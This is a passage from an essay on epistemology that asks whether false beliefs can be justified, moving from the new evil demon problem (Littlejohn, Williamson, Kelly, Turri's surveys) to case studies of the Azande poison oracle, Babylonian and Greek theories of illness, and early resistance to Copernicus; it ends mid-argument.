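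Observation and Sufficiency are enough to refute anyone who makes reliability or truth a condition of justification, because together they describe justified beliefs that are neither reliably formed nor true. Cohen needs Equality only for the stronger, internalist claim that nothing outside the mind makes any difference to justification. Equality alone proves little, since a sceptic can accept it and add that neither Audrey nor Cooper has any justified beliefs. Littlejohn also points out that Audrey and Cooper might be justified in believing the same things even though Audrey's reasons are better.

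The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* lists several reliabilist replies, including Goldman's distinction between two kinds of justification. The factive view faces a wider difficulty. A reliabilist who concedes that Cooper's beliefs are unjustified can still say that Gettier's Smith was justified in believing that Jones would get the job. On the factive view, neither Cooper nor Smith was justified, because both were wrong.

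The best-known defenders of the factive view are Timothy Williamson, who thinks that only beliefs amounting to knowledge are justified, and Littlejohn. Littlejohn argues that believing something, unlike staying undecided, closes the question, and that a justification must be good enough to warrant closing it. On his view, if the belief is false, closing the question was a mistake, and what looked like a justification was not one. Williamson's view would also explain Pollock's verdict on the lottery, since nobody can know from the odds alone that a particular ticket will lose.

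### Justification and excuse

Defenders of the factive view still have to explain why Cooper seems so reasonable. Their explanation relies on the distinction between justifications and excuses, which J. L. Austin explored in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who justifies an act argues that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. Someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility, perhaps because they slipped, were pushed, or misunderstood what was going on.

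Littlejohn agrees that we think well of Cooper. But we would also think well of him if he merely had a good excuse, so our reaction doesn't show whether his beliefs meet the standard for belief. To know that, we would have to work out what the standard is. Littlejohn sees no reason to expect that a careful person can always meet a genuine standard, however badly misled they are.

In *A justification for excuses*, Littlejohn draws a parallel with the law of self-defence. Agnes uses force against a man who is attacking her. Bertrand has similar information and is in the same state of mind, but the man he hits only looks like an attacker. It would be outrageous to treat Bertrand as a thug. Yet a bystander who knew the facts should help Agnes and stop Bertrand, because Bertrand's victim had a right not to be hit. Littlejohn concludes that Agnes's act was justified and that Bertrand has only an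 excuse. He adds that a justified belief justifies the acts it makes reasonable. If so, Bertrand's belief that he needed to use force was not justified either.

The argument depends on this link between belief and action, and a critic can reject it, as Littlejohn says Cohen does. If a terrorist has disguised himself perfectly as an electrician, Cohen thinks that a person with no evidence of the disguise should believe he is an electrician, and yet that it is irrational not to shoot him. Few people will be comfortable with that conclusion. But without the link, we can't infer anything about Bertrand's belief from a verdict on his blow.

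Littlejohn also distinguishes justified believers from justified beliefs. Cooper has done everything anyone could expect of him, so he is a justified believer, although his beliefs are not justified. Robert Audi had compared someone fooled by a vivid hallucination to a surgeon who does everything skilfully but loses the patient. The surgeon should feel regret but not guilt, and Audi took this to show that the hallucinating person's belief is justified. Littlejohn can agree about the surgeon's feelings and reply that the operation still failed.

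### Williamson's three norms

Williamson's *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios* gives a more systematic account of what Cooper gets right. It starts from any standard, or *norm*, and derives two further ones:

- Comply with the norm.
- Be the kind of person who is disposed to comply with it.
- Do what a person with that disposition would do in your situation.

Madison's *On Justifications and Excuses* explains them with the example of a law against jaywalking. Suppose somebody drags a law-abiding woman across the road. She has broken the law, but she still has the disposition to obey it. Or suppose an anarchist paints a fake crosswalk that looks exactly like a real one, and she uses it. She has broken the law again, but she has done what any law-abiding person would do there. Neither crossing was justified, but she has an excuse for both.

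Williamson's basic norm for belief is to believe only what you know. Cooper breaks this norm because he believes that he has lit his stove but doesn't know it. He is still disposed to believe only what he knows, since the same habits of mind would give him knowledge if the demon left him alone. He also believes what anyone with those habits would believe in his place. He therefore meets both derived norms, which on Williamson's account gives him an excuse but not a justification.

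The scheme improves on simply calling Cooper blameless because it distinguishes careful mistakes from careless ones. Someone who believes a falsehood through wishful thinking breaks the same basic norm as Cooper but doesn't have his excuse.

### Lost keys and scrambled brains

Cohen and Comesaña argue in *Rationality and Truth* that the factive view has consequences every day, not only in far-fetched cases involving demons. Suppose your child takes your car keys while you are in the shower. Your belief about where they are has become false, so on Williamson's view it has also become irrational, although nothing in your reasoning has changed. Everybody makes mistakes of this sort several times a day, about whose turn it is to do the dishes or what time it is.

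Their second objection concerns one of Williamson's own cases. A device scrambles a woman's brain so that she fallaciously concludes that one candidate deserves a job more than another, although her evidence strongly supports the opposite conclusion. Williamson says that she still meets both derived norms. He regards her case as another sceptical scenario, with the interference at a slightly different point. Since her belief is plainly unjustified, he concludes that meeting the derived norms does not amount to justification.

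According to Williamson, we call Cooper rational because we notice that he meets the derived norms and mistake this for rationality. Cohen and Comesaña reply that we should then be equally tempted to call the woman rational, and nobody is. She is blameless, but she has reasoned badly against her evidence, while Cooper has reasoned well from his. We seem to think well of him because of this difference, which the derived norms don't capture.

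In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra argues that Williamson stated the last of his norms too roughly, and that the believers in such cases do not meet a more careful version of it. This would help Williamson separate Cooper from the woman with the scrambled brain, but he would lose his argument, because he could no longer point to someone who meets that norm and is obviously unjustified.

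Madison has a similar case. One man believes something because he sees that it is so. A second, who is a brain in a vat, believes it because he seems to see it, and a third believes it because someone has brainwashed him. All three are blameless, but the brainwashed man's belief is clearly worse than the other two. Littlejohn replies that brainwashing gives a person an *exemption*, not an excuse. Exemptions cover people who, like infants, lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Bertrand's capacities were intact, and so are Cooper's.

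This is a better answer than Williamson's, but it brings the two sides close together. On this account, Cooper is excused because he responded sensibly to what he had to go on, which is very nearly what Cohen and Comesaña mean by calling him rational.

Some critics still think an excuse is too little, an objection Cameron Boult calls "excuses are not enough". The deceived thinker's beliefs seem to deserve approval, whereas an excuse only protects people from blame. Madison supports this objection by asking what there is to criticise in such beliefs. If Cooper had refused to believe that he had hands, or had suspended judgement about it, he would have been open to criticism. Yet suspending judgement would have kept him within Williamson's norm, and it is hard to accept that he would have met the standard for belief by doing something so unreasonable.

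Littlejohn would answer that we often correct people without faulting them, and that telling a blameless person they are wrong still criticizes the belief. Madison agrees that false beliefs are defective in some way, but denies that every defect in a belief breaks a rule. Cohen and Comesaña make the same point with music. A pianist who leaves out notes from a Mozart sonata plays it incorrectly, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have played it differently.

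### What the demon gives its victims

Williamson has a further reason to deny that Cooper is rational. He identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows, so Cooper, who knows hardly anything about the world around him, has hardly any evidence about it. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, accepts much of Williamson's view because scientists and lawyers normally cite known facts as evidence, but he thinks the view gives the wrong answer in the demon case.

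His argument starts with ordinary deception. Suppose you watch someone toss a coin fifty times, apparently fairly, and it lands heads every time. The coin is in fact fair and the result is a coincidence, but Kelly says that you would be rational to believe the coin is biased. Bayes's rule supports this. A fair coin lands heads on every toss in only about one of every 1.1 quadrillion sets of fifty tosses, so even if you had thought that only one coin in a million always lands heads, you should now put the odds at about a billion to one in favor of this being such a coin.

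Kelly then describes a murderer who frames the butler by planting the butler's fingerprints on the weapon and searches about disposing of a body on the butler's computer. The plan works only on people who follow the evidence, since the murderer would do better to appeal to prejudice if they did not. Kelly thinks the demon does the same thing on a larger scale. It gives its victims misleading evidence, and they go wrong by responding to it rationally.

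Defenders of Williamson's account of evidence can look for this evidence in what the victim knows. Cooper doesn't know that there is a stove in front of him, but perhaps he knows that there appears to be one. Kelly replies that people seldom form beliefs about how things appear, as distinct from how they are. He imagines two victims who respond to appearances in the same way, though only one of them also forms beliefs about those appearances, and it would be strange if only that one were rational.

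Kelly's solution is to count experiences as evidence alongside known facts. A headache justifies you in believing that you have one, though the pain itself is not a known fact. Similarly, how things look to Cooper can justify what he believes about the stove. Audrey has the same experiences but also knows many facts that Cooper doesn't, so she has more evidence. Kelly therefore accepts Sufficiency but denies that the two thinkers are equally well supported. Audrey's extra evidence helps explain how she can know things, while Cooper's evidence is still enough for rational belief.

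This treatment of the case seems the most convincing, though critics may find it untidy to count such different things as evidence. It also suits real history, where evidence can mislead people without anybody having planted it.

### What people say when asked

Philosophers on Cohen's side have often claimed that his verdict is obvious. In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*, Turri tested whether other people share it. He gave 961 US residents one of two stories, with the belief true for half of them and false for the other half. In one story, Maria owns over ten thousand watches and relies on an extremely accurate but imperfect inventory, which lists a 1990 Rolex. Participants learned whether she has the watch, then chose what she should believe on a scale from "I definitely have one" to "I definitely do not have one".

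When the belief was true, 72 per cent said that the character should hold it outright, compared with 28 per cent when it was false. The most common answer for the false belief was the more cautious "probably". It made no difference whether Turri asked what the character "should" believe or what it was "justified", "rational" or "reasonable" to believe.

In a second experiment, 210 people read about Victor, who seems to see a fox. After excluding those who had misunderstood the story, Turri got these results:

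| Share of readers who said that Victor | Fox is there | No fox is there | Victor is a brain in a vat |
|---|---|---|---|
| should believe he is looking at a fox | 91% | 24% | 39% |
| has good evidence for it | 79% | 29% | 28% |
| knows it | 68% | 13% | 21% |
| could properly be blamed for thinking it | 22% | 16% | 19% |

Turri writes that 10 per cent of readers said Victor should believe in a fox that wasn't there, but his test statistics imply 11 of 45, or 24 per cent. Readers' answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree between an ordinary false belief and the brain in a vat, so they seem to have reacted to the falsity of the belief and not to the fantastic setting. Only their judgments of blame were unaffected by whether the belief was true. In a third experiment, 72 of 91 people said that a normal man looking at a fox has better evidence than a brain in a vat with the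 same experience. Kelly could welcome that result, but not the low figures for good evidence in the table.

The wording may partly explain those figures. Readers had to choose between saying that Victor "has good evidence" and that he "only thinks he has good evidence", and they may be tempted to say the second of anyone who is wrong. Turri later tested such wording in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, with 399 people and the story of Maria's watches. When Maria's belief that she had the Rolex was false and the choice was between "does justify" and "does not justify", 70.8 per cent said that her evidence "does justify" the belief. When the choice was between "actually does" and "only seems to", 19.6 per cent said that it "actually does". When the belief was true, the figures were 100 and 90.6 per cent.

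When asked the plainer question, most people agreed with most philosophers that a false belief can be justified. Whether the belief was true still affected their answers, since nearly three in ten disagreed when it was false and nobody did when it was true. Readers also knew the truth about the watch while Maria did not, so some may have been reporting what they themselves would believe.

It is also doubtful that the public understood the questions as philosophers do. Mortini (2025), in *Epistemic justification and the folk conceptual gap*, criticises similar surveys for asking about a technical notion without explaining it. He cites a study of a large collection of English texts, in which 91 per cent of uses of "justified belief" were in philosophical contexts. Outside philosophy, people speak of justified actions or emotions. The criticism is weaker against Turri's first experiment, where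 everyday words such as "reasonable" produced the same pattern.

People's use of "know" is no tidier. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 people in the United States whether a character named Steve knows various scientific claims. More than half said he knows a false claim if he is confident of it, but only about a quarter said he knows a true, well-supported claim if he is unsure of it. Few epistemologists would revise their theories of knowledge to fit these answers. Turri's results do show that Cohen's verdict is not common sense, but the argument for that verdict has to rest on cases like the framed butler, not on how many people agree with it.

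### What becomes of the ancient flat-earther

If Cohen and Comesaña are right, an early Babylonian who thought that the earth was flat was justified as long as his evidence supported the belief strongly enough. Kelly's view implies the same. A reliabilist can agree if she describes the Babylonian's method broadly enough. She can still deny that Cooper's beliefs are justified, because no way of forming beliefs about one's surroundings is reliable in the demon's world.

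On the factive view, the Babylonian's belief and the modern flat-earther's are both unjustified, but the two believers differ in their excuses. The modern one has no excuse if he dismisses good evidence out of suspicion. The Babylonian has some excuse, though a weaker one than Cooper's, because a person disposed to believe only what he knows might have noticed that he had seen very little of the earth and left its shape an open question. Cooper had no such warning. Someone who accepts Williamson's norms may therefore judge the Babylonian a little more harshly than Cohen and Comesaña would, even after allowing for excuses.

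Part of the disagreement is about words. Littlejohn says that "ought" can have an objective sense, which takes account of all the facts, and a more subjective one. He means the objective sense, so he thinks critics concerned with the subjective one don't disagree with him. Cohen and Comesaña complain that "epistemic justification" is a technical phrase with no settled meaning, and prefer to talk about rationality. Littlejohn could say that Cooper's beliefs break an objective rule, and Cohen and Comesaña could say that Cooper is rational, without contradicting each other.

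They do contradict Williamson if, as they interpret him, he thinks that a false belief cannot even be rational. The lost keys example is strong evidence against that view.

A blameless mistake may still leave something to put right. Bertrand plausibly owes something to the man he hit, even though nobody should blame him, and this is hard to explain if we say simply that he was justified. The Babylonian owed nobody anything for being wrong about the shape of the earth, so it matters little whether we call him justified or merely blameless. The choice matters more when people act on a false belief and hurt others, and still more when the belief is itself a moral one, since philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses anyone.

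## Illness blamed on spirits and witchcraft

People in nearly every known society have blamed some illness on spirits, gods or witches. This belief led people to accuse their neighbours and sometimes to kill them, whereas believing that the earth was flat seldom hurt anyone. People also had far more chances to notice that they were wrong about illness than about the shape of the earth, because there were always sick people to observe.

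### How common the belief was

In *Theories of Illness* (1980), the American anthropologist George Peter Murdock compared written accounts of 139 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. He called a cause of illness natural if modern medicine would accept it and supernatural if not. The natural causes were infection, stress, ageing, accidents and violence, and the supernatural ones included fate, broken taboos, loss of the soul, attack by spirits, sorcery and witchcraft. According to van der Geest's Dutch review of the book, *Correlerende misverstanden*, Murdock found supernatural causes about twice as often as natural ones, and found them dominant 120 times as often. Belief in attack by spirits was nearly universal.

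Van der Geest thinks the counts badly distort what people believed. Murdock's coders found no natural explanation of illness in 32 societies, including the Incas, the Balinese and the Tallensi of West Africa. The Tallensi surely knew that a snakebite or a fall from a tree could harm them. Anthropologists wrote about beliefs that seemed strange to them and left out the ordinary ones, and the coders then treated the omissions as evidence of ignorance.

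*Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe*, a newer study by Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. Its coders recorded only whether a society commonly explained disease supernaturally, without assuming that it had no natural explanations as well. They found such explanations in 92 per cent of 109 societies. The published version covers 114 societies, and Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events* gives that version's figure as 96 per cent.

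*The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny, 2024) argues that belief in harmful magic arose separately many times, since the ancestors of the African and Australasian peoples who hold it parted at least 80,000 years ago. But if sickness prompts the same suspicion everywhere, and recovery seems to confirm it, these peoples' agreement adds little evidence that such magic is real, just as the agreement of the forty office workers added little when they had all seen the same empty hook.

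### A Babylonian handbook

In the eleventh century BCE, a Babylonian scholar named Esagil-kin-apli arranged the *Sakikkû*, a diagnostic handbook for the exorcists who treated the sick, on forty clay tablets. The opening tablets list omens that an exorcist might meet on the way to a patient's house. A black pig, for example, meant the patient would die. Other tablets go through symptoms from head to foot, and separate groups cover seizures and the illnesses of women and infants. A typical entry describes a symptom, names the god, demon or ghost whose "hand" is on the patient, and predicts recovery or death.

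Some of the observations are excellent. One entry describes a seizure in which the patient's left eye turns aside, his lip puckers, saliva runs from his mouth, and the limbs on his left side jerk like those of a slaughtered sheep. According to the entry, the exorcist can drive the demon out if the patient stays aware during the attack, but not otherwise. A modern neurologist would recognise this as a seizure confined to one side of the brain and would also ask whether the patient stayed conscious.

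Experience could correct the handbook's predictions, because a patient either died or didn't, but it could not easily correct the causes the handbook gave. If a scribe had replaced one god's name with another's, every prediction of death or recovery would have stayed the same. The name mattered only for treatment, because the exorcist used it to decide which god to appease, and it was very hard to judge whether the treatment worked. A Babylonian exorcist might therefore have been able to forecast the course of a disease reliably without having a reliable way to explain it.

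### The poison oracle of the Azande

Philosophers usually discuss the Azande, a people of central Africa. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Portuguese edition of a 1937 anthropological study, describes their life in the late 1920s. The Azande believed that some people inherited a witchcraft substance in their bodies and could harm others with it, sometimes without knowing. They blamed every death on witches.

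The Azande understood ordinary causes. When a granary collapsed, they knew that termites had eaten through its supports, but they blamed witchcraft for its falling just when particular people were sitting underneath. They used witchcraft to explain why a misfortune struck a particular person at a particular moment, which ordinary causes alone did not explain.

To find out who was responsible, they consulted an oracle. They mixed *benge*, a red powder made from a forest creeper, with water and squeezed the liquid into a chicken's beak. The powder acts much like strychnine, so some birds died and others recovered. A questioner spoke to the poison inside the bird, explained the case in detail, and told it to kill the bird if the answer was yes and spare it if the answer was no.

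Serious matters required two birds. Suppose the question was whether a man had committed adultery, and the first bird died, which meant he was guilty. The questioner then gave poison to a second bird and told the oracle to spare it if the first answer was true. A verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. The table shows the possible results, where p is the chance that any one bird dies if the poison works at random.

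| First bird | Second bird | Verdict | Chance if deaths are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty | p(1 − p) |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent | p(1 − p) |
| Dies | Dies | Invalid | p² |
| Lives | Lives | Invalid | (1 − p)² |

The reversed question is a demanding check in one way, because it prevents a very strong or very weak poison from giving a verdict. But if each bird dies at random with probability p, "guilty" and "innocent" are equally likely whatever the value of p, so the procedure works like a fair coin. A random oracle will also contradict itself at least half the time, since p² + (1 − p)² is never less than one half. Evans-Pritchard reports that the poison oracle contradicted itself in about half of all double tests, as one would expect from chance. In the two sessions he records question by question, 8 of the 16 birds died.

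He did not think anybody was cheating. The operators were usually boys between 12 and 16, who worked in front of everyone who had an interest in the answer. A man who faked a verdict about who was bewitching him would only have left himself exposed to the real witch.

The Azande expected contradictions from the poison oracle and had explanations for them. The collectors might have picked the wrong kind of creeper, somebody might have broken a taboo, or a witch might be interfering. The Azande also blamed sorcery, angry ghosts, angry owners of the forest where the creeper grew, and poison that was old or overused. At one session a man named Bamina asked whether he would die if he moved to a certain settlement. The oracle said no, then said this answer was false. One man suggested it was tired, like a chief who has been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had foreseen some misfortune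 short of death and was trying to warn him.

### Why experience did not correct the belief

Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a certain fever recover, whether or not anyone performs a rite for them. The rite will seem to work for most families who use it. A family that uses it for three separate cases has a 51 per cent chance of seeing all three end in recovery.

Bayes's rule shows how much the conclusion depends on how people interpret failures. Suppose one theory holds that a healing rite does nothing, and another that it raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent. Each recovery favours the second theory by 9 to 8, and each death favours the first by 2 to 1. If 100 patients have the rite and 80 recover, the whole record favours the theory that the rite does nothing by about 85 to 1. But if people explain away every death by saying that a broken taboo or a witch would have spoiled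 even a good rite, the deaths no longer count as evidence, and the 80 recoveries alone favour the theory that the rite works by about 12,000 to 1.

Even a correct calculation requires knowing how many people recover without the rite, which nobody knew. A village that gave the rite to every patient could not find this out. If a village had treated 50 people and left 50 untreated, the treated group would have done better about 45 per cent of the time by chance, even if the rite had no effect. Detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 200 people in each group.

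People also avoided testing the oracle's warnings. If it said that a man would die in a new house, he would not move there, so nobody would learn whether the warning was true. By Evans-Pritchard's account, the Azande never had reason to consider all the oracle's failures together. They met each contradiction separately and could easily explain it on its own. The general contradiction became obvious only when an anthropologist set the cases side by side in a book.

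The Azande had no rival theory that predicted illness better. They did not know about bacteria and viruses, and a theory of poisons would not have explained why a man was ill and his brother was well. Van der Geest observes that many people today would attribute the difference to chance, which he says is as metaphysical an idea as witchcraft. He is right that nobody can see chance, but saying that illness strikes by chance implies that it does not depend on neighbours' envy, and somebody with good enough records could check that.

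### Strong and weak justification

Goldman, a reliabilist, addressed such cases in *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988). According to Mattey's *Reliabilism*, Goldman imagines someone in a pre-scientific culture with no notion of probability, statistics or experiment. This person makes predictions by a method that everyone around him approves of, such as astrology. Goldman asks whether his beliefs are justified.

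Goldman feels drawn to both answers. The method is a bad one, and even if a prediction came true we would not say that the man had known it. Yet he has every reason to trust the method and is in no position to find its flaws. Goldman concludes that there are two conceptions of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified if it comes from a reliable method that the believer acquired in a suitable way and has no reason to doubt. It is *weakly* justified if it comes from a bad method but the believer is not to blame for using it. Goldman gives four conditions that are together enough for weak justification:

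1. The method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer does not think that it is unreliable.
3. The believer has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. There is no process that the believer thinks reliable which, if used, would lead him to think the method unreliable.

A Zande man who accepts the oracle's verdict that a neighbour's witchcraft has made his mother ill meets condition 1, because the oracle is no better than a coin toss. He meets condition 2 because he relies on the oracle to decide where to live and whom to marry. Whether he meets condition 3 is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as having a way of telling.

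Condition 4 concerns the other methods he trusts. He has other oracles, but he thinks they are less reliable than the poison oracle. He can appeal to the king, but according to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a study of divination in Cameroon, the king's oracle was of exactly the same kind. None of these would lead him to distrust the poison oracle, so he seems to meet condition 4 as well.

Goldman also distinguishes *processes*, the basic ways in which a mind forms beliefs, from *methods*, which people learn. On this view, a Zande might have sound perception and memory and go wrong only in the method his culture taught him. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, replies to an earlier version of Goldman's programme and doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. One basic process is to search memory for whatever fits a new experience. This process is reliable only if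 the stored beliefs are mostly true, which depends on the culture that supplied them.

### Could anyone have kept count?

An obvious objection is that a person without science could have listed an astrologer's predictions, marked the ones that came true, and seen that the method was useless. Goldman replies that the astrological establishment may have ways of explaining away its failures that an ordinary person can't expose. This reply fits the Azande well, since they had eight such explanations.

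A critic might also say that reliable methods are always available, however backward the culture. Goldman, who had left this question open in 1979, replies that the word "available" is vague, as is the notion of weak justification. The available evidence could be only what a person is thinking about, everything in his memory, or even whatever he could learn from others with some effort. But Goldman thinks that on any normal understanding of the word, nothing available to the astrologer's client would have shown that the method was unreliable.

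This seems right about the client, but it is less clear about a Zande elder who had consulted the oracle for decades. He could have asked it ten questions whose answers he already knew. If the poison works at random with even odds, about five of the oracle's ten answers would have been wrong. Half the double tests would have been invalid, so each valid verdict would have taken four birds on average and all ten about forty, which would have been expensive but within a prince's means.

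The elder could have blamed witches for those five. He could then have kept believing in the oracle's hidden power, but an oracle that witches corrupt half the time is no use as a guide. The Azande already came close to such a test. When several birds survived in a row, they sometimes told the poison that if it was a good oracle, it should kill the next one.

The Azande never investigated further because, Evans-Pritchard explains, they did not think of benge, the oracle poison, as a substance with fixed effects. When he asked what would happen if somebody kept giving poison to a bird that the oracle ought to spare, one man supposed that it would burst sooner or later. So the ordinary patient was weakly justified. An elder or prince with long experience and plenty of chickens was a borderline case, because Goldman's word "available" is vague.

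### The demon's victim, and a gap in the definition

Goldman reaches the same conclusion about the thinker deceived by a demon. The thinker does not believe that his perception is unreliable and has no way of finding out, so his beliefs are weakly but not strongly justified.

Somebody might object that the victim does have a reliable method: he could take all his present beliefs as premises and conclude that his perception is unreliable. The method would be reliable because its only answer is true. Goldman doubts that this is a method at all. He also says it is not available to the victim, because there is no natural way to reach it by applying his existing processes and methods to his actual beliefs and experiences. This makes "available" more precise and helps explain why germ theory was not available to a Babylonian exorcist.

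In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Ernest Sosa points out a gap in the definition, which is that a person might be wrong about where a belief came from. Suppose that a man believes his neighbour is a witch and thinks he got the idea from a dream, although he regards dreams as worthless. In fact he got it from a diviner, whom he trusts and has no means of checking, so he meets Goldman's conditions. But he is hardly blameless, since he thinks the belief has a worthless source. Sosa therefore requires that the believer neither regard the belief as badly formed nor have an available way of discovering that it is.

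Sosa also imagines a victim whose beliefs contradict his own experience. He believes, for example, that he has a splitting headache when he feels no pain. He is still weakly justified under the repaired definition, although something has clearly gone wrong in his thinking. Unlike his beliefs, those of the Azande fitted both their experience and what everyone around them said. This makes the Azande more than blameless, which Goldman's purely negative conditions do not show.

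Weak justification applies to a belief, not to what people do because of it. When a Zande oracle named a witch, the accused could blow water on the dead bird's wing as a sign of goodwill, and the matter might end there. Planer and Sterelny write that the Gebusi of New Guinea had a very high rate of killing in the 1970s, and that most of the killings followed accusations of witchcraft. People in both places may have had equally good reasons for the belief, but someone who intends to kill has much more reason to check it first.

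### Whether scientific standards apply

Goldman treats the oracle as a method for finding things out, and a bad one. The British philosopher Peter Winch rejected this view in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). Evans-Pritchard had said that the Azande reason well but start from notions that do not match reality. Winch objected that what it means for something to be real depends on a way of speaking, and that Zande talk of witches has its own standards for what is real, as science does. He compared Zande rites with Christian prayer. Someone who prays for a thing and does not receive it has not carried out a failed experiment. In his view, the rites express an attitude to life's uncertainties and are not an attempt to control them. This position is close to epistemic relativism, the view that beliefs are justified only by a community's own standards.

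Winch's best evidence is a contradiction in Azande beliefs about witchcraft. The Azande believe that a son inherits witchcraft from his father. If an autopsy proves that one man was a witch, every man in his clan should be one too, because they all descend from the same male line. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande see the sense of this argument but do not accept its conclusion. Winch took this to show that the Azande were not building a theory, and that Europeans are mistaken to push Azande ideas towards a contradiction the Azande have no interest in.

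Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, disagreed. In *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967) he argued that traditional religious ideas are theories, which people use to explain, predict and control events, much as scientists use atomic theory. He thought such theories were sometimes partly right about illness, because a bitter quarrel may make a weakened person ill. The questions people asked the oracle support him. Bamina asked whether he would die if he moved, and others asked who was making a relative ill. The Azande also threw away poison that spared every bird, as anyone would discard a broken instrument. Winch's comparison with prayer may suit some rites, but not these consultations.

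Timm Triplett's *Azande Logic versus Western Logic?* (1988) rejected the suggestion that the Azande reason by a different logic. Evans-Pritchard's report supports Triplett, because people who see the sense of an argument about clans must already share the logical rule behind it. They may not care about its conclusion, just as people everywhere leave awkward implications unexplored, or they may avoid it with a further belief, such as that witchcraft can lie inactive in a man all his life.

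Horton argued that such theories lasted because traditional societies had little awareness of any alternative. Later evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Planer and Sterelny report that the Yolngu of northern Australia used Western medicine in the 1970s and still firmly believed in sorcery. *Sorcery and witchcraft beliefs on the front line of public health response* reports that people in Papua New Guinea often still blame sickness on sorcery, which can delay treatment and lead to attacks on the accused.

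People can also hear about an alternative without having good reason to accept it. Traditions of Conflict's *The Cause of Illness* retells a story from the anthropologist Alma Gottlieb, who urged Beng villagers in West Africa to boil their drinking water during an outbreak of Guinea worm. Her friend Yacouba asked whether she could see any worms in the water, and she admitted she couldn't. He added that if worms did come through the water, witches had put them there, and boiling it would not stop witches.

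According to the blog, Yacouba's logic was as good as Gottlieb's, since both relied on what their societies had taught them. But Gottlieb's theory, unlike Yacouba's, predicted that families who boiled their water would escape the disease. Testing this would have been slow, since the worm emerges about a year after a person drinks the water. Until then, Yacouba had a visitor's word against everyone else's, so his doubt was reasonable, but his refusal even to try boiling the water was less so.

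### A Greek doctor against the healers

Around 400 BCE, an unknown Greek doctor wrote *On the Sacred Disease*, a treatise on epilepsy that survives among the works attributed to Hippocrates. Healers who treated the disease with purifications and spells said it came from the gods. Like the Babylonian exorcists, they identified the god from the symptoms. If a patient cried out like a horse, they blamed Poseidon, and if he foamed at the mouth and kicked, they blamed Ares.

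The Hippocratic treatise *On the Sacred Disease* argued that epilepsy was no more sacred than any other disease. If being astonishing made it divine, then fevers that return every third or fourth day should be divine too, and nobody thought they were. The treatise also held that epilepsy ran in families and attacked phlegmatic people but not bilious ones, although a god could strike anyone. Healers forbade their patients to eat goat meat or sleep on goatskins, yet the Libyans of the interior lived on goats and slept in their skins, which should have made them ill if goats caused the disease. The treatise recommended cutting open the head of an epileptic goat, and said the brain would be wet and foul-smelling.

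The most damaging argument in the Hippocratic treatise *On the Sacred Disease* concerns the healers' record. They took the credit when a patient recovered and blamed the gods when he died, so they would have looked successful whether or not their rites did anything. Readers who had trusted purification because patients got better now had an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop counting recovery as evidence for the rites. This argument worked without a better theory of epilepsy, which the treatise lacked. *On the Sacred Disease* attributed the illness to phlegm that flowed down from the brain and blocked the air in the veins, especially when the wind blew from the south. The treatment based on this theory was probably no more effective than the healers' rites.

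His evidence that epilepsy was natural was weaker. Many Greeks believed that the gods punished families for generations, which could easily explain why the disease was inherited. A god might also cause seizures by flooding the brain. The author did not deny that the gods played a part in illness, since he held that all diseases were equally divine and equally human. A reader could also have noticed that he was competing with the healers for patients.

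A careful reader of the treatise should therefore have stopped trusting purification and become much less sure that a god caused epilepsy, without accepting the theory about phlegm. A farmer who had never heard of the treatise still met Goldman's fourth condition, but the reader no longer did, because ordinary reasoning that he already trusted would have led him to doubt the healers' method.

The Azande also admitted that a man might cheat with the rubbing-board oracle, a wooden device that anybody could manipulate, but they never suspected cheating with the poison oracle. Suspecting some practitioners did not weaken their trust in the method, since they could always turn to one they thought was honest. The Greek author's argument went further, because it would have counted against the healers even if they had all been sincere.

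## The unmoving earth

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the earth turns on its axis once a day and circles the sun once a year. Many of Europe's best astronomers rejected the idea for more than a century. Unlike the Azande, who had no better theory of illness to weigh against their own, these astronomers knew of the right theory, and they could point to measurements that seemed to refute it.

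### How a turning earth would have looked

The earth seems to stand still while the sun crosses the sky, and most people have taken this as reason enough to think that the earth does not move. In *An Introduction to Wittgenstein's Tractatus* (1959), Elizabeth Anscombe recalls that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, her teacher, once asked her why people call it natural to think that the sun goes round the earth rather than that the earth turns. She supposed it was because it looked that way. He then asked what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth turned. Anscombe realised that she had never given "it looks as if" a clear meaning in this case.

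A sunrise looks the same whether the sun climbs or the horizon drops, so seeing one doesn't favor either explanation (the likelihood ratio is 1). Wittgenstein's question therefore undercuts the argument from appearance, but it doesn't show that the earth turns.

People also argued that a moving earth would cause a constant wind and leave the clouds and birds behind. Galileo answered them in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) by describing the closed cabin of a ship. As long as the ship moves smoothly, butterflies fly about and water drips into a jar just as they do in harbour, because everything on board shares the ship's motion. This is a good answer, but Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, points out that Galileo was wrong to conclude from it that no experiment could reveal the earth's rotation. Rotation, unlike smooth motion in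 a straight line, has small effects that physicists later detected.

### The size of the stars

The yearly motion seemed easier to test. As the earth goes round the sun, we see each star from different places, so it should appear to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers call this shift *parallax*, and express it as the angle that the radius of the earth's orbit would span if seen from the star. Nobody had seen any parallax, and Copernicus said the stars were too far away for anyone to notice it.

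Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer with the best instruments of the sixteenth century, saw what this implied about the size of the stars. To the naked eye, a star has a width. Its apparent width is its true width divided by its distance, and its parallax is the radius of the earth's orbit divided by the same distance. Dividing the first by the second removes the distance:

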